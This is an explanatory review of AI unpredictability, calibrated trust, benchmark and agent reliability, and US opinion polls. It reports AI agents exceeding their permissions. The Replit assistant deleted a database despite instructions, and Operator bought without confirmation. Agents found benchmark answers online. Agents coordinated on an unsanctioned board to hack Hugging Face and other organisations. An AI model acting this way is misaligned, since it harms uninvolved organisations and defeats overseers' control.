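# How people perceive the unpredictability of AI, and how far to trust AI tools

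## What it means for an AI tool to be unpredictable and for trust to be calibrated

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as ChatGPT answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write computer code in response to ordinary language. Most of them use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text. Lawyers, doctors, consultants and members of the public all use these tools, and all have difficulty spotting errors because a wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for false or invented content that a tool presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Here, a tool is unpredictable when its user cannot tell beforehand whether, where or how it will fail. Even a tool with good average results can be unpredictable. The question of how far to trust such tools is older than language models, and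 much of the vocabulary for it comes from research on autopilots and factory controls.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their illustration "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It then adds the word to the phrase and computes fresh probabilities for what follows. If the draw yields "all", the likeliest next word becomes "the", at 0.77. The loop repeats until the answer is complete. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the principle is the same.)

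A model answers questions by the same procedure. A question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* makes "Charles" a probable next word, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, and "Charles" makes "Darwin" probable. Developers also train models further on questions and instructions, which strengthens the pattern. But the loop itself includes no step that checks the answer against a store of verified facts. Where the training text was thin or contradictory, the model still produces an answer in the same fluent prose. Many current products add a web search, which gives the model better material to continue from, but the loop still generates the wording of the answer.

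### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call an AI tool unpredictable may mean that it gives different answers to the same question, that small changes in wording change its answer, that it is good at some tasks and bad at others for no apparent reason, or that it does something nobody asked for.

Sampling can produce different answers to the same question. With the probabilities above, two runs from the same phrase would pick the same next word only about one time in three (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Developers can narrow the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory should make the output identical every time, but in practice it often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model was sent the prompt "Tell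 me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. That difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts differ from that word on. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts matched, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

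Eighty different texts do not amount to eighty different answers, since a text that says "Queens" and one that says "New York City" can agree. In repeated runs of identical prompts at temperature 0, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new output. These figures count changes in wording and don't show how often the substance changed. Users also can't always lower the temperature to 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that some models that reason at length before answering do not accept that setting.

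A model that always gives the same answer to identical prompts can still be sensitive to wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded school science questions without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of two models, one of them the small Mistral-7B, fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. In a minority of cases, the rewording turned a wrong answer into a right one. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded prompts, after discarding any rewording that either of two checking models had rejected, and detected no statistically reliable shift. However, it measured one particular tendency in how models make choices, so the result is only weak evidence about accuracy in general.

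In ordinary use, people who reword a message tend to change its content too. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who consulted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about the same imagined brain haemorrhage. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. But only one user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign, and each had a single conversation, so chance in the sampling could also have played a part. Neither user could have told these explanations apart, or known that one more detail might matter so much.

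AI tools succeed at some tasks people find hard and fail at others they find easy, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. In the same medical study, models given the full scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in only 56.3%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because naming any one of a list of acceptable conditions counted as a success. Still, most people would expect an adviser who can name the illness to know whether it needs an ambulance. That expectation comes from experience with human experts, whose related skills usually go together, and it is a poor guide to what a language model can do.

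AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, add a fourth difficulty. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can take a different path on each run even at temperature 0, because its actions change the environment in which it takes the next step. Its mistakes are also harder to ignore than a bad paragraph, because the agent may have acted before anyone looks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

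Asking a tool the same question twice tests whether it is consistent, not whether it is correct, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. For a user, though, consistent failure may be better than erratic failure, and a measure proposed by Rabanser and colleagues helps show why. For each task, they take the agent's success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so it scores 0.36. After some trial and error, the first agent's user can learn which two tasks not to give it, but the second agent's user can't learn a similar rule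 from any amount of experience, because every task fails equally often.

### Trust, reliance and the study of automation

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people interact with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or lets it bias decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who then have to work around it.

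On their account, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases. The operator will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and can learn to ignore the alarm even though it is 99% accurate.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still draws on, examines why people fall into misuse or disuse. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether a person accepts, changes or rejects a chatbot's answer. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, which also depends on workload and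 self-confidence. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes too long, while a junior employee with a deadline may use a draft she has little faith in. Researchers therefore cannot infer what people do with a tool's answers from a questionnaire about trust, or what people believed from a record of the answers they accepted.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

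Calibration is only part of their account, which also covers resolution and two kinds of specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large difference in what the system can do produces only a small difference in trust. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions rather than the system as a whole, for instance trusting a chatbot to shorten a letter but not to supply case citations. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes with circumstances, which for an AI tool could include a new version of the model. An autopilot has a limited set of modes, and a pilot can learn each one. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, so its capability is hardly a single quantity that trust could match. Calibrated trust in AI therefore has to mean trust that fits the tool's reliability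 on the task at hand.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, applied the idea to chatbots in an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. They prefer "undertrust" to "distrust", to stress the benefits people miss by being too cautious. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the importance of the task. One wrote: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". The researchers count this as calibration, but it fits the 2004 definition awkwardly, because a tool does not become more accurate when an error would do no harm. The stakes change how much risk of error a person can accept, and so how much checking is sensible. The participant used the word "trust" to describe a reasonable adjustment in reliance.

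### Two error rates and a worked example

Users can rely on a tool too much or too little, and each error needs its own measure. The overreliance rate is the share of a tool's wrong outputs that the user accepts. The underreliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three users each decide which to accept.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
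|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Accepts 80 answers, mostly the right ones | 76 | 4 | 20% | 5% |

The user who accepts 80 of the tool's 100 answers at random has, on average, the right level of trust, because the tool is right 80% of the time. A survey that compared her stated trust with the tool's accuracy would show a perfect match. But she still accepts about 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects about 16 of the right ones. About 68 of her 100 decisions are correct, compared with 80 for the user who accepts everything. She would do better to reject every answer if accepting a wrong one does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, and to accept every answer if it does less.

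The random user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. This shows in the sum of two rates, the share of wrong answers a user accepts and the share of right answers they reject. For anyone who accepts answers without regard to their quality, the sum is 100%, however many they accept. It is 100% plus 0% for the user who accepts everything, and 80% plus 20% for the random user. For the user who picks mostly right answers, it is 25%. In Lee and See's terms, the random user has good calibration towards the tool as a whole but no resolution. Rabanser and colleagues draw a parallel distinction for the confidence that an AI system attaches to its own output. A tool that printed "80% confident" beside all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, but the label would not help a user find the 20 mistakes.

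Whether a real user can do as well as the one in the last row depends largely on the kind of unpredictability she faces. If the 20 wrong answers all concern, say, recent tax changes, she can learn not to use the tool for those questions. If they are scattered through the hundred with nothing to mark them, general experience of the tool will not be enough, and she will need to verify answers by checking them against a source or method independent of the AI. She may also not find out how well she is doing. Researchers can calculate both rates in an experiment because they know the right answers in advance, but a professional who accepts a wrong answer at work may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it from a client or a judge.

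## How reliable AI tools are when they are tested

Most evidence about the reliability of AI tools comes from tests in which researchers know the right answers or can establish them. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Results are usually reported as a single accuracy figure, the share of tasks a model gets right when it attempts each one once. Some researchers also run every task several times to see how consistent the results are, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate and compare that with how often it succeeds. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

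### Accuracy in news and legal research

One of the largest tests of consumer AI tools is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They reviewed 2,709 responses from free or consumer versions of the tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses, and an issue of any size in 81%.

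The 45% combines different faults. According to a trade-press report, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% of responses had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% is the relevant figure for readers who only want to know whether the facts are right, though sourcing problems also make answers harder to check. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its responses. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the sample, the other three averaged about 35%.

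An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares this with 37% in the later study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of that study, since the figure for all the broadcasters was 45%. A drop that large within a year is a reason not to quote either study as a measure of today's assistants.

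Legal research tools should have an advantage over general chatbots, because they search a database of cases and statutes and pass the text they find to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested several such products on more than 200 open-ended legal questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not choose them afterwards to suit a result. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a 2024 summary of the work, reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. The general-purpose model GPT-4 had a rate of 43%, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in the web journal LLRX. Retrieval therefore helped, but some products benefited more than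 others.

The same article reports an earlier Stanford study of general-purpose models, in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. GPT-4's rate on legal questions was 58% in this study and 43% in the other because the two studies used different questions. All three models are several generations old, so their rates are now only of historical interest. The figures for the specialist products are also dated, and LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading that study with caution because it appears to describe older versions. Only a new test on the same questions could show how much the current versions have improved.

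Even with an up-to-date error rate, a lawyer would know little about whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of simple look-ups and 40% of questions about recently overturned cases. A test with two look-ups for every harder question would give an overall error rate of about 17%, which isn't the tool's error rate on either kind of question. A lawyer who asks mostly about overturned cases could get more than twice as many wrong answers as she would expect from the test. The wrong answers would also sound as confident as the right ones, as lawyers have discovered after filing citations to cases that did not exist.

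### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation for that confidence. It divides the problem into two stages. A peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. With enough text it rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are arbitrary, so it can get one right only if the date was in its training text. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use an old statistical result: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only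 once, they expect the model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". The second stage of the argument is that it often doesn't because benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

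Results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, show how much this scoring can hide. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the test counts wrong answers separately from questions that a model does not attempt. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last two are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
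|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
| Score per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs one point | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The more cautious model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 of a point. With a penalty of one full point, both models would score below 0, which is what a model would get by declining every question. Even though it declined more questions, the more cautious model was still wrong on more than half of those it answered.

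Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold *t* in each benchmark's instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. On average, a model would then gain points by answering only when its probability of being right is greater than *t*. The researchers want this rule in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

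The proof that guessing raises a model's score under the usual scoring is simple and hard to dispute. But the researchers did not measure how much of the hallucination in current products comes from scoring. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model can still score higher by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Search does help with many factual questions, though, and OpenAI notes that some models now score close to 100% on SimpleQA. The 75% error rate of o4-mini therefore does not show how often current tools get short factual questions wrong.

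AI models still hallucinated on harder questions in 2026. The blog Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. These figures are second-hand. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so out of every 100 questions it gave about 37 wrong answers and declined to answer about 6.

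### Repeated attempts and stated confidence

Rabanser and colleagues measured AI agents' consistency and confidence as well as their accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' software tools fail, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task.

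On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks. Its outcome consistency was 0.85, on a measure that gives a task 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and less if the results are mixed. A task that succeeds four times and fails once scores 0.36, and one that splits three to two scores 0.04. An average of 0.85 therefore means that between about 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. A user who got a good result on one of those tasks could not count on getting another the next day.

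Users could in principle use an agent's stated confidence to decide which results to check, provided the agent tends to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Good calibration does not guarantee this, so the researchers also measured discrimination, which is how often the agent reported higher confidence for the success across all pairs of one success and one failure. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its user would gain almost nothing by checking the low-confidence results first.

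Another agent on the Princeton tracker completed fewer tasks, 74.6%, but scored 0.75 for discrimination. Its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the most accurate agent. Someone with time to check only a few results might do better with this agent, because its confidence ratings better indicate which tasks it failed.

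Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration across the 15 models had improved noticeably in recent releases. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had become worse for some of the newest models. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded the instructions. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy after rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and does not always use the same one.

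The team's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This contrast is partly due to how the two are scored. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness was already near its maximum for many models. Even the least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.69 for reliability, so the best agents had much less room to improve their reliability score than their accuracy. The results for consistency and discrimination are more informative than the overall score, but they come from only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

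The researchers have also corrected their own work. An early account, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but the formula counted any task with mixed results as completely inconsistent. The corrected scores are 55% to 87%. The researchers also found that some agents had visited public websites that held copies of the GAIA answers, so they blocked those sites and ran the tests again. Without such an audit, a benchmark can count a looked-up answer as a solved problem.

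### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how AI agents' success varies with the length of the task. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long skilled professionals take on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizons are the human times at which the curve gives it a 50% or 80% chance of success. They measure how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it works, since an agent usually finishes far faster than a person would.

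In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A manager who read only the first figure might give the agent tasks that take a person two working days, and it would fail at about half of them. To reduce failures to one in five, she would have to choose tasks less than a fifth as long, and many employers would still find that failure rate too high.

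The curve gives a rough idea of how short tasks would need to be for higher success rates. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so cutting the task to about a fifth of its length multiplied the odds by four. If the same pattern continued, the success rate would be 94% (odds of 16 to 1) for tasks of about 36 minutes and 98% (64 to 1) for tasks of about 7 minutes. These figures are only illustrations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

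An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With experience, a user could learn to recognise some of the tasks in the first two groups. METR's tasks also come with automatic checks that show whether the agent succeeded, while most work has no such checks.

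METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview probably indicates that the model had reached the limit of the test. When an agent succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The estimates also depend on METR's choices. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks and new testing software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake then cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

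The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a particular client or office. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of paid work, so an accountant or a translator cannot use a figure measured on software to estimate how often an AI tool will fail at their own work.

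## What opinion surveys show about trust and use

Opinion polls record what people say about their beliefs about AI tools and how often they use them. Asking a representative sample of adults the same question every year can detect changes that interviews would miss. In the United States, polls from 2024 to 2026 show that the use of AI chatbots rose steeply, while how far people say they trust the answers changed much less. Polls from autumn 2026 show widespread concern about AI systems acting on their own, although it is hard to tell whether that concern is new.

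### Use has grown faster than trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults carried out from 17 to 23 February 2026 by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Of those surveyed, 49% said they ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024. In 2024, Pew asked a slightly different question, whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The change in wording is unlikely to explain the rise, because someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up could say yes to the 2024 question but would probably say no to the new one.

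AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre linked to the Associated Press, also found that daily chatbot use grew, from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Pew's figure for daily use was higher, at 24%, probably because Pew asked about every kind of use, while AP-NORC's questions focused on where people get information.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful source on trust in what AI tools produce. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked how often they could trust "the information generated by AI", offering four possible answers. The university had asked the same question in April 2025, so the report's trend tables allow a direct comparison.

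| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI information almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |

In March 2026, 21% of adults thought they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time, and 76% thought they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. The changes in trust since 2025 are within the poll's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, but the rise in the use of AI for research is much larger. At least 30% of adults were using AI for research without saying that they could trust it most of the time.

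Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls this a striking contradiction, but it need not be one, because people can use a tool for some tasks and not others. WTOP News' *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (2025) describes an audiologist who plans her meals with ChatGPT but avoids it for medical advice, having seen chatbots invent facts about subjects she spent years studying. Her behavior would be consistent with answering "only some of the time" to Quinnipiac's question. Interviews are a better guide than polls to why people keep using tools they distrust.

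People who say they know more about AI tend to trust it more, but they also worry more. In the Quinnipiac poll, about a quarter of those who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI thought they could trust its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Doubts about accuracy also keep some people from using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that most non-users in the Pew survey gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though the most common major reason was lack of interest.

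### Trust in health information

Survey questions about AI in general hide large differences in trust between subjects. In 2024, KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that 54% of adults trusted chatbots to give reliable information on practical tasks such as cooking, but only 29% trusted them on health and 19% on politics.

Use of AI for health has since grown quickly. In a survey of 2,480 US adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. In an earlier KFF poll of 1,343 adults, conducted in February and March 2026, 69% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health in the past year trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else.

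The 69% applies only to users, who made up 29% of adults. Together, the figures for users and non-users imply that about 33% of all adults trusted AI on health, not much more than in 2024. Users may trust AI more because good experiences build trust, or because people who already trust AI are more likely to ask it about their health. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

KFF's May survey also asked people how confident they were that they could tell whether health information from AI was true. 56% were at least somewhat confident, compared with 69% of those who used AI for health every month. In 2024, 42% were confident, but that question covered information of every kind, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. KFF did not test whether people could tell true answers from false ones, so the regular users' confidence could reflect either real skill or a failure to notice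 mistakes.

Of those who had used AI for physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other health professional, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. These figures are an imperfect measure of how often people verified AI's answers, because some may have planned to see a doctor anyway and others may have asked about something too minor to need one. For 41% of users, a major reason for turning to AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A wrong answer at that point could keep someone from seeing a doctor who would have corrected it.

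### Trust at work and in other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In the survey, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% agreed that such products and services made them nervous. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people agreed with both statements. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people in Southeast Asia, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

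The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. In the 2025 results, 58% of employees used AI regularly or semi-regularly, and 53% trusted it at work. In India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The survey was online and included too many young, urban and educated people in some emerging economies, which may have exaggerated AI use across the whole workforce in countries such as Nigeria. The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

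The 53% and Quinnipiac's 21% come from different questions, so they don't show that employees trust AI more than twice as much as the American public does. The Melbourne researchers asked whether people rely on AI outputs to inform decisions and feel comfortable sharing the information that AI tools need. An employee might do both and still intend to check an AI draft line by line. Quinnipiac asked how often people could trust information from AI, which is closer to a judgement of accuracy.

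### Public opinion after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably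 stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The attacks affected organisations that had not asked the agents for anything, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which affects its user. By mid-September, leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and pollsters were asking the public about control.

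A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September found that most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be a good thing. Both polls came before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

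About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked people in October to rate possible consequences of AI, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

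These polls do not establish that the public has stopped worrying about wrong answers and started worrying about systems that act by themselves, although their results, read on their own, suggest it. None of them asked about both worries in the same words before and after the summer. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) gives results from August 2025 on permanent job losses (71% concerned), political chaos (77%), electricity use, AI companions, education and military targeting. It has no results on AI acting on its own or on people getting wrong answers to their questions, so the comparison lacks a baseline for either worry.

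Some broader questions allow a comparison over time, and the answers have changed little. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% told AP-NORC in the autumn that it was developing too fast. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while almost all AP-NORC respondents chose one of its three answers. The lack of a "not sure" option should, if anything, have raised AP-NORC's figure.

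The share of people in Reuters/Ipsos polls who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. But even a perfectly random sample of 1,277 people has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so chance could account for the rise. By contrast, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion had become more positive, with 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

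Worry was also high before any of the incidents. In June 2026, 73% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that they were worried about the increased use of AI, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, and 68% had said so in 2023. The September figure was also 73%, but that question was about AI companies.

Doubts about accuracy also remained. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. When AP-NORC asked what would make people likely to consider information factual, verification by an AI bot or agent came last of twelve characteristics. However, AP-NORC also says that confidence in AI-generated information had improved since 2024.

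Most likely, many Americans fear a loss of control when a pollster raises it, and pollsters began to raise it more often in 2026. The fear may also have grown over the summer, but these polls cannot show by how much. People can also worry about the companies and the technology while finding the tools useful. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. In November 2026, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) put confidence in tech leaders at 33%, lower than for the other groups in the survey. Someone could lack confidence in these leaders and still believe most of what a chatbot tells them.

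### What a question about trust leaves out

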